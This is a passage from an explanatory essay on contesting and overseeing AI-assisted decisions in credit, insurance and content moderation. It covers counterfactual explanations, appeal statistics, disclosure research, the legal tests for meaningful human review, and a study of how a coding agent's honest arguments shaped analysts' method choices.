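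The applicant may in fact earn €31,000, and the bank may have taken its figure from an old payslip. The sentence would still describe the system correctly, but the applicant couldn't use it to spot the mistake without knowing what income the bank had used. If the letter had said "with an income of at least €30,000", the applicant would have seen the problem.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between recourse, getting a better decision in future, and contestability, challenging a decision already made. Advice on recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was sound and that the applicant should change. Someone who contests a refusal believes the bank made a mistake, and the bank may prefer that nobody finds it. Huang and Grote consider information useful if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger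 a review, even if it isn't enough to win one. The sentence about €3,000 doesn't meet even this low standard.

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. In this invented example, any one of four changes would have led to approval:

| "You would have been approved if..." | Use next time | Ground for a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| your income had been €3,000 higher | Earn more | Only if the bank has the wrong income |
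| you had not missed a payment in March | Wait until it no longer counts | Only if there was no missed payment |
| you had lived in another postcode | Move | Perhaps, if the postcode stands in for race |
| you had been a man | None | Yes, probable discrimination |

A bank can truthfully tell a rejected applicant about one change to their data that would have reversed the decision, while withholding another that would reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote cite other researchers' term for this, "explanation hacking". Software often picks the counterfactual that requires the smallest change to the applicant's data, but Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a characteristic the bank isn't allowed to use. A single counterfactual will rarely both reveal discrimination and help with recourse, because discrimination mostly involves characteristics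 people can't change, and the explanations that help most with recourse are about things they can.

Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A hiring system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Every combination of changes therefore needs its own test. With n characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

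Counterfactuals are more useful to people who have relevant information that the model lacks. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The explanation is that his risk would be lower if he ate meat. That makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The explanation gives him a good argument against the rating, if he knows enough about iron, anemia and thalassemia to make it.

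The Court of Justice therefore wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but the kind it suggests often won't. However, the court referred to the effect of variations in the data in general, which could mean giving more than one convenient example. It also noted that people have a separate right to see the data an organisation holds about them. An applicant who used both rights would see the €27,000 in their data alongside the advice about €3,000 more, which is a reasonable solution for someone who knows to ask for both.

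### Whether people recognise a wrong refusal

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, on whether people recognise grounds for objection. It asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants. Participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and one of four kinds of explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

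Three of the five decisions wrongly refused the applicant. In one, the algorithm recorded a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection alone. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table shows how many people challenged each refusal.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant fact ignored |
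|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Facts it used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| The same, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same again, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Nearly all participants spotted the wrong data, whatever the explanation. When the algorithm's reasoning was at fault, people who learned more about it were less likely to object. Adding the exact rule to the explanation reduced challenges by 12 percentage points in one case and 5 in the other. About 94% of participants accepted the one correct refusal, so they weren't challenging every decision.

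Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule made sense. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier result with medical students, who could confirm every symptom in an explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis. People who got the explanations that made them worse at the task were also more likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72% of those who got the plain list of data).

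This result is a problem for the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a letter about "the procedure and principles actually applied" seems closer to the explanations in the lower rows of the table than to the one in the top row. But every group in the experiment got an explanation, so it can't show that people would do better without one. The "right" answers in the two harder cases also came from the researchers' simplified model of who misses payments. Few of the people refused by real lenders earn £280,000, and real lenders use other criteria.

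The high challenge rates are weak evidence of how often people would appeal real decisions, because challenging took one click and three of the five decisions were wrong. Applicants at a real bank would have to notice the problem without a prompt and then act on it.

### How often people appeal and win

American health insurers have to report appeals, so they are one of the better sources of figures on how often people contest decisions. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers claims for care already received under plans sold on the government website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment under private plans in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people.

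The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal decisions about online content to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals since this right began. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

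| Decision | Appeals | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Denied claims, HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | At least 262,982 of about 85 million (0.3%) | 34% |
| Denied treatment requests, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of 4.1 million | 81%, in full or in part |
| Online content and accounts, EU, two years | 165 million | 30% |
| The same, largest platforms, late 2025 | 45.3 million decided | 39% |
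| Independent dispute bodies, EU, late 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85% |

Neither source on online content gives the total number of decisions people could have challenged, so their figures show how often people win appeals but not how often they appeal. Very few disputes go beyond the platform. Maynard counts about one submission to an independent body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

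The reversal rates don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but none of these sources separates denials made by software from those made by a doctor or by both. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the denial was a mistake, since a doctor may simply have sent in a missing document.

### Why so few people appeal

Some people don't appeal because they have nothing to complain about. On HealthCare.gov, a quarter of the reasons for denying claims were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% concerned whether the care was medically necessary. A patient whose clinic accidentally billed twice loses nothing when the insurer rejects the second bill. Clinics can also send a corrected claim instead of appealing. The 0.3% appeal rate therefore understates people's willingness to contest decisions. In a 2023 KFF survey, about one in ten insured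 adults who reported a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

Others don't know they can appeal. In the same survey, only 40% of people believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% believed they had this right.

People may also expect an appeal to be a waste of time. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose content had been removed from social media platforms. Many of the 230 respondents who had appealed found the process difficult. Of the 245 who hadn't, some didn't know how to appeal and others didn't think anyone would reply. Complaining can also carry a penalty. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, according to Maynard.

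The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile also applies to appeals. Suppose an appeal takes four hours, the person values an hour at €20, and the chance of winning is 40%. The time is worth €80, so appealing is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than €200. By that calculation, CK should have given up on a €10 phone contract very early. Small wrongs can therefore go unchallenged even when everyone affected has read the explanation and knows the decision is wrong.

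There is much less information about who appeals. These official figures count appeals, not people, and don't break them down by income, age or education. In health insurance, either the patient or the doctor can appeal, so some of the persistence may come from doctors' offices. KFF found that the share of denials appealed varied between Medicare Advantage insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Patients' personalities are unlikely to explain all of this variation. How an insurer handles denials and what it tells people about their rights could well matter more.

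### Why winners don't represent everyone else

About 80% of appeals in the Medicare Advantage figures succeeded, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be different. For example, two very different insurers could report the same figures. Suppose each denies 1,000 requests and receives 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed. For simplicity, assume that every appeal is decided correctly.

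| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong denials reversed on appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 27 | 707 |
| Right denials appealed without success | 22 | 22 |

Two insurers could both report that 11.5% of their denials led to an appeal and 81% of those appeals succeeded, even if appeals corrected more than three-quarters of Insurer A's mistaken denials and only about one in nine of Insurer B's. Someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed to tell the two insurers apart.

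Success also depends on who hears the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent treatment requests in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers more careful in deciding appeals themselves. If so, patients benefit from the outside reviewer without having to read or write anything more.

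Platforms' reversal rates vary even more, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, according to Maynard. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive weaker complaints or be less willing to admit it was wrong, and the reversal rate alone can't show which.

### Help with making a challenge

People in the credit experiment were very good at noticing wrong data, so the easiest improvement is probably to show applicants the data the bank has on them. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm that it is correct and up to date. A bank could do this before it decides, which would spare the applicant an appeal, but it wouldn't help with errors in the model's reasoning.

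Huang and Grote propose letting people question the system themselves. A loan applicant could ask whether a different postcode would have changed the result, then try a different age, instead of relying on the counterfactual the bank chose to send. Stewart proposes a similar right to test a system with altered inputs, without seeing how it works inside. Operators would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

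An applicant who can ask only, for example, five questions has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help applicants. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. Behm knew about the disorder but might not have realised that it could affect the test result. A case worker who had been told about the disorder could have suggested asking whether a better test result would have led to an interview. Reports from previous jobs, which showed that the disorder had not affected Behm's performance, would then have supported Behm's case.

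A case worker who dealt with many refusals could also get to know a particular bank's system, which no single applicant can do. But if each refusal took two hours at €36 an hour, helping everyone in a group of 1,000 would cost €72,000. Helping only the 50 who asked would cost €3,600, but would miss the people who didn't know they had a case. The bank would also be a poor employer for case workers, because it has an interest in which questions people ask. Huang and Grote present the idea as one practical option, but they haven't tested it and don't say how much cost is reasonable.

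Few studies have examined whether explanations help people appeal. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, observes that most studies measure whether explanations make decisions seem fair, and argues that researchers should study explanations together with the right to contest. An explanation that makes a wrong refusal seem fair could harm the person affected by discouraging an appeal.

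A lender could test whether explanations help people contest wrong refusals by randomly varying the letters it sends to refused applicants. Some would get the usual reasons, others would also get the data on file, and a third group would get both, plus a simple appeal form and a case worker's phone number. Independent reviewers would re-examine a sample of refusals from each group, including some that nobody had appealed. The best letter would lead people to challenge the largest share of wrong refusals. It might not produce the most appeals, because a clear explanation can also persuade someone that the lender was right.

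## Who can be held to account when few people read

A better letter might help more applicants challenge a refused loan, but many would still do nothing. The bank could settle the few challenges it received and keep using a faulty credit model on everyone else. Whether the bank has to answer for the other refusals depends on who else can demand an explanation and what they can do if the explanation is poor.

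### What accountability adds to publishing reasons

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which can be a person, such as a manager or journalist, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

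Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model refused the loan because of existing debt. The bank has given information and perhaps a justification, but by this definition it is accountable only if someone can ask why the model gives debt so much weight, decide the answer isn't good enough, and impose consequences on the bank.

Bovens treats possible consequences as essential to accountability, because without them the actor is only passing on information. The consequences needn't be fines, and the forum needn't impose them itself. An audit office usually can't force a ministry to change anything, but it can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, ProPublica's reporters had no power over Cigna, but a regulator or court that reads their figures may have power over it.

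Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If a bank posts a description of its credit model on its website, the description is addressed to nobody in particular, and nobody has a duty to examine it. Consulting customer groups before introducing the model does not make the bank accountable either, because accountability in this sense concerns what an organisation has already done. But people can be more careful when making a decision if they expect to have to answer for it, and the best arguments for requiring explanations depend on this effect.

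### How a few careful readers could protect everyone

The economic version of the argument comes from consumer contracts, which hardly anyone reads either. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argue in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* that lawmakers deciding whether to intervene should ask whether the market as a whole is producing worse prices and terms than a competitive one would, not merely whether many consumers are uninformed. If enough customers compare terms, sellers have to offer good ones, and customers who never read the terms benefit too.

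For example, say a company sells software for €100 to 1,000 people, fair contract terms cost it €20 per customer, and it has no other costs. With fair terms it earns 1,000 × €80 = €80,000. With unfair terms it saves the €20 but loses everyone who reads the contract. If 300 people read it, the company earns only 700 × €100 = €70,000, so it makes more money by treating all 1,000 fairly. The break-even point is 200 readers, or 20%. In general, fair terms are more profitable when the share of customers who read the contract exceeds the cost of fair terms as a share of the price.

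This "informed minority" argument has influenced American law. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeal ruling on a software licence, relied on competition between sellers to protect consumers. According to *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, the drafters of a set of legal principles for software contracts expected disclosure to help an informed minority emerge, which would avoid the controversy of regulating the terms directly.

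Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, checked whether such a minority exists. They used January 2007 browsing records for 45,091 American households that visited the websites of 66 software companies. Each company posted its licence online but let customers buy or download without opening it. Shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that charged for software. Among those who reached the checkout, 6 of 3,534 (0.17%) had opened one. In half of the visits where shoppers opened a licence, they looked at it for less than half a minute, although the average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

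That is about two readers per 1,000 customers, while the example needed 200. The €20 in the example is realistic, since Bakos and colleagues estimate that a year of customer support, just one of the terms buyers care about, costs around 20% of the price. With two readers in 1,000, a seller would gain from fair terms only if they cost less than about 20 cents per €100 sale. Shoppers didn't learn about the terms elsewhere either, since in 148,552 visits only three people opened a page about licences on any of 25 popular review and news sites. In the version published in 2014, with 90 companies, there were again one or two readers per 1,000.

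Florencia Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that disclosure, at least in this context, was "a complete failure in practice". But the study doesn't show that the licences were unfair, because a company may also offer decent terms to protect its reputation.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against mandated disclosure in general. In their view, each new notice competes for attention with all the others a person receives, and many people would rather not study the decision at all. Lawmakers keep requiring more notices because they cost the government very little and offend almost nobody. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that shorter and simpler notices would solve the problem. Their case is strongest against notices meant to help people choose between products. An explanation of a refusal goes to someone who may already have a grievance and can become evidence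 in a dispute.

The 0.17% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would read an explanation of why their own loan was refused. In Chan's lending experiment, about 45% of participants asked for an explanation even though the decisions were about strangers.

Even with more readers, the informed-minority argument might not work for AI decisions, because it also requires that readers can take their business elsewhere. A refused applicant can try another bank, but the first bank loses only business it has already turned away, and a migrant can't choose another Home Office. The argument also requires that the seller can't treat readers better than everyone else, but an appeals procedure makes it easy to favour those who complain. If a faulty model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 20 complain, the bank can approve those 20 and leave the model alone, so the other 980 stay refused.

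A persistent reader can still help others by going to court. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract led to a ruling on what explanations people throughout the EU can ask for. But that required a court with power over the firm, the kind of body Bovens calls a forum.

### Faults that no single reader can see

It takes fewer readers to discover a fault than to punish it through the market. The software company PC Pitstop once offered money in its licence to anyone who read that section and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, no one claimed the $1,000 prize for four months. Still, one reader was enough to discover the clause, because it was the same in every copy.

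Suppose a bank sends explanations to 10,000 people, 1% of them read theirs, and each reader has a 5% chance of noticing a fault that the explanation shows. (These figures are invented.) If all 10,000 explanations show the fault, 100 people read about it and about five notice. The prospects are much worse for a fault that affects fewer people:

| People whose explanation shows the fault | Expected number who notice | Chance that anyone notices |
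|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

The defence of transparency holds up fairly well in the top row. It fails in the bottom row, where the bank has made an error such as mixing up one applicant's debts with a stranger's. That error will almost certainly go unreported unless the applicant happens to be a careful reader. Even in the top row, the five who notice the fault don't know about one another, and each may assume it is a one-off.

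The table also holds only if the fault is visible in a single explanation, and discrimination often isn't. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of women and 25% of men, and gives every refused applicant a true and sensible reason, such as a short credit history. No applicant could discover the difference in refusal rates from their own letter, even if all 10,000 read every word.

Someone with all the bank's records could find within minutes that outcomes for women and men differed by 5 points. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points, so this one needs explaining. An advice centre that had seen the outcomes for 50 women and 50 men would learn almost nothing, because chance alone could produce a gap of 17 points. The full records wouldn't prove discrimination, since the women and men may have had different finances, but a regulator could use them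 to ask the bank a precise question.

Watchdogs therefore need pooled records more than well-written letters. American mortgage lending already has them. Under a 1975 law, most lenders report each application with the applicant's race and sex, the outcome and the reasons for any refusal. Regulators and journalists use the data to look for discrimination.

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict content. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They could compare how much each platform restricted, on what grounds, how quickly, and how far it relied on automation. No user could have made that comparison from individual notices.

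They also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a large share of the data was inconsistent, especially X's. The platforms had followed the database's structure only in part, and that structure didn't fully suit what they had to report. The statements also leave out the moderated content, so a researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech but usually can't check whether a particular post was hateful.

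The database helps watchdogs spot odd patterns, but it is a poor basis for judging decisions. Outside researchers would struggle to resolve its inconsistencies alone because they can't make a platform correct its entries. The European Commission can investigate and fine the largest platforms, so the researchers' work matters most when the Commission follows it up.

### Whether having to give reasons improves decisions

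Another defence of transparency is that it can work even if nobody reads the explanations. A bank that has to list its reasons may stop using the embarrassing ones before anyone sees them. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews research on disclosure laws and concludes that they often have little effect on the people who receive the information but a considerable effect on those who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

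Loewenstein and colleagues describe a "telltale heart effect", in which organisations that have to disclose something behave better because they overestimate how closely others will look at it. The name comes from the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer believes that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. A bank might remove postcodes from its credit model to avoid having to disclose them. This would protect every applicant, including those who throw away the letter explaining their decision. But the bank may eventually learn that nobody is looking and lose this incentive.

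Disclosure can change behaviour for the worse through moral licensing, in which people who have been open about a problem feel freer to take advantage of it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment. Participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so the participants ended up worse off than without the disclosure. Staff at a bank that tells applicants "we used AI to assess your application" might likewise feel that they have done their duty.

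The discipline also depends on writing the reasons before making the decision. Someone who must justify refusing a loan before doing so may discover that there isn't a good reason. If a language model writes the justification afterwards, nobody has to find a good reason before refusing.

Even people who write their own reasons for a decision may leave out how they reached it. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Anthropic's coding agent. They evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to roll it out or discontinue it. This required four choices about method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Both options were defensible each time, and a secret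 coin flip determined which one the agent argued for.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

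Both options were reasonable and the agent had to argue honestly, so these analysts weren't accepting bad advice. An analyst who finds an argument convincing may see no reason to say where it came from. The study was small, and no real farms were at stake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. When the agent argued directly for or against the programme, the effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and could have been due to chance.

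But the effect on the four choices of method is far too large to be chance, and those choices affected the final recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four choices alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. A watchdog who read only the analysts' justifications would have thought the analysts had made up their own minds. To see the influence of the coin flips, the watchdog would have needed a record of what the agent had argued and when.

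People left such influences out of their explanations long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices, which swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement. A loan officer could likewise give sincere written reasons that leave out something that influenced the decision.

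### Blame without control

An officer who signs a decision and gives reasons that don't mention the AI also takes the blame if the decision was wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

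One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was shut.

A more recent case shows that the person may share the fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

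Mitchell and colleagues observe that responsibility for overseeing AI agents similarly falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "double-check" the output, but the products contain almost nothing to help them do so effectively. The developer only has to add a line of text to be able to say later that it warned the user.

Overseers should sometimes take the blame, depending on how much control they had. Chan's participants penalised people who had refused to look at the AI's reasons, and an overseer who can never be at fault has little cause to look. A loan officer who has ten minutes for each file and ignores a clear explanation on the screen can fairly be blamed. But it would be unfair to blame an officer with 300 files a day for missing the influence of a postcode that the explanation left out, because the bank chose both the caseload and the model.

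Reviewers cannot fix some faults, whatever their caseload. Banks notes that reviewers acting alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias in AI-supported decisions, and argues that they need to work with developers, who can change the system. An officer who suspects that the score penalises women should therefore have someone to report it to. After that report, responsibility for the next such refusal moves from the officer to whoever could have fixed the model.

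### When the law counts a person as involved

A company can have a legal reason, too, for putting a person between its AI and the public. Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the UK and California draw a similar line. To prevent sham reviews, all three set conditions for what counts as human involvement:

| Rules | What human involvement requires |
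|---|---|
| EU: regulators' guidance on the GDPR | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data and gives more than a token approval |
| UK: data protection law as amended in 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far profiling produced the decision |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | A reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision |

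California's test is the most specific, and businesses have to comply with the rules from January 2027. The UK's is the most open, which lets regulators and courts adapt it but leaves banks less sure what they have to do. The EU adds a safeguard when two companies are involved. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so an agency can't avoid the rules just because a loan officer at the bank signs the refusal.

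A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on each file, as Cigna's doctors did on average, would probably fail all three tests. An officer who studies each file for five minutes, understands the score and has full authority to reject it would probably pass all three, even if they follow wrong recommendations exactly as often as right ones. So would many of the physicians in the heart-sounds trial, most of whom never realised that the AI had stopped working. The tests check whether a person had the opportunity to judge and made an effort, but not whether they caught any errors.

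It is also hard for outsiders to prove that anyone made an effort. The company holds the evidence, and the easiest kind to produce is a statement from the reviewer. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment could have signed such a statement in good faith. Records of how long reviewers spend on each file, what they open and how often they override the AI would be harder to dispute, but they don't measure the quality of the review.

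### Proving that oversight works

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, proposed in 2022 that institutions should have to prove the value of human oversight before they rely on it. He had examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Worse, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because someone appears to be checking them.

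Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public, serving as what Bovens calls a forum, could then review this case and reject it before the agency went ahead.

The evidence could come from a trial with known errors. In the earlier invented example, a bank made fewer correct decisions with a loan officer's review than it would have without it. A public body with those results couldn't present its reviewer as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find a better model, or decide without AI.

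The proposal would have to deal with the limits of trials. Reviewers may be alert during a trial and careless a year later, so the agency would need to repeat it. Some errors are too rare to appear in most trials. If one recommendation in 10,000 is catastrophic, about 90% of trials with 1,000 recommendations would contain no catastrophic ones, so a reviewer who would have stopped one would get no credit. An agency could also use a poor result as an excuse to remove the reviewer and keep the algorithm, so Green's demand that it justify the algorithm itself is important.

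Public authorities in the UK already have a more modest duty to inquire, known as the Tameside duty after a council near Manchester that fought a government order to reorganise its schools in 1976. The House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the council. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. An immigration official who accepts a recommendation without opening the file might be acting unlawfully, even if the recommendation came with a good explanation.

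The Tameside duty requires a decision-maker to actually check, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to. But the duty binds only public authorities, not a private bank. Courts also generally step in only if no reasonable authority would have thought the authority's inquiries sufficient.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached a related duty, the duty to consider equality, partly because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force used the software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. Ed Bridges, the Cardiff resident who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software was biased, which a passer-by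 could not have done.
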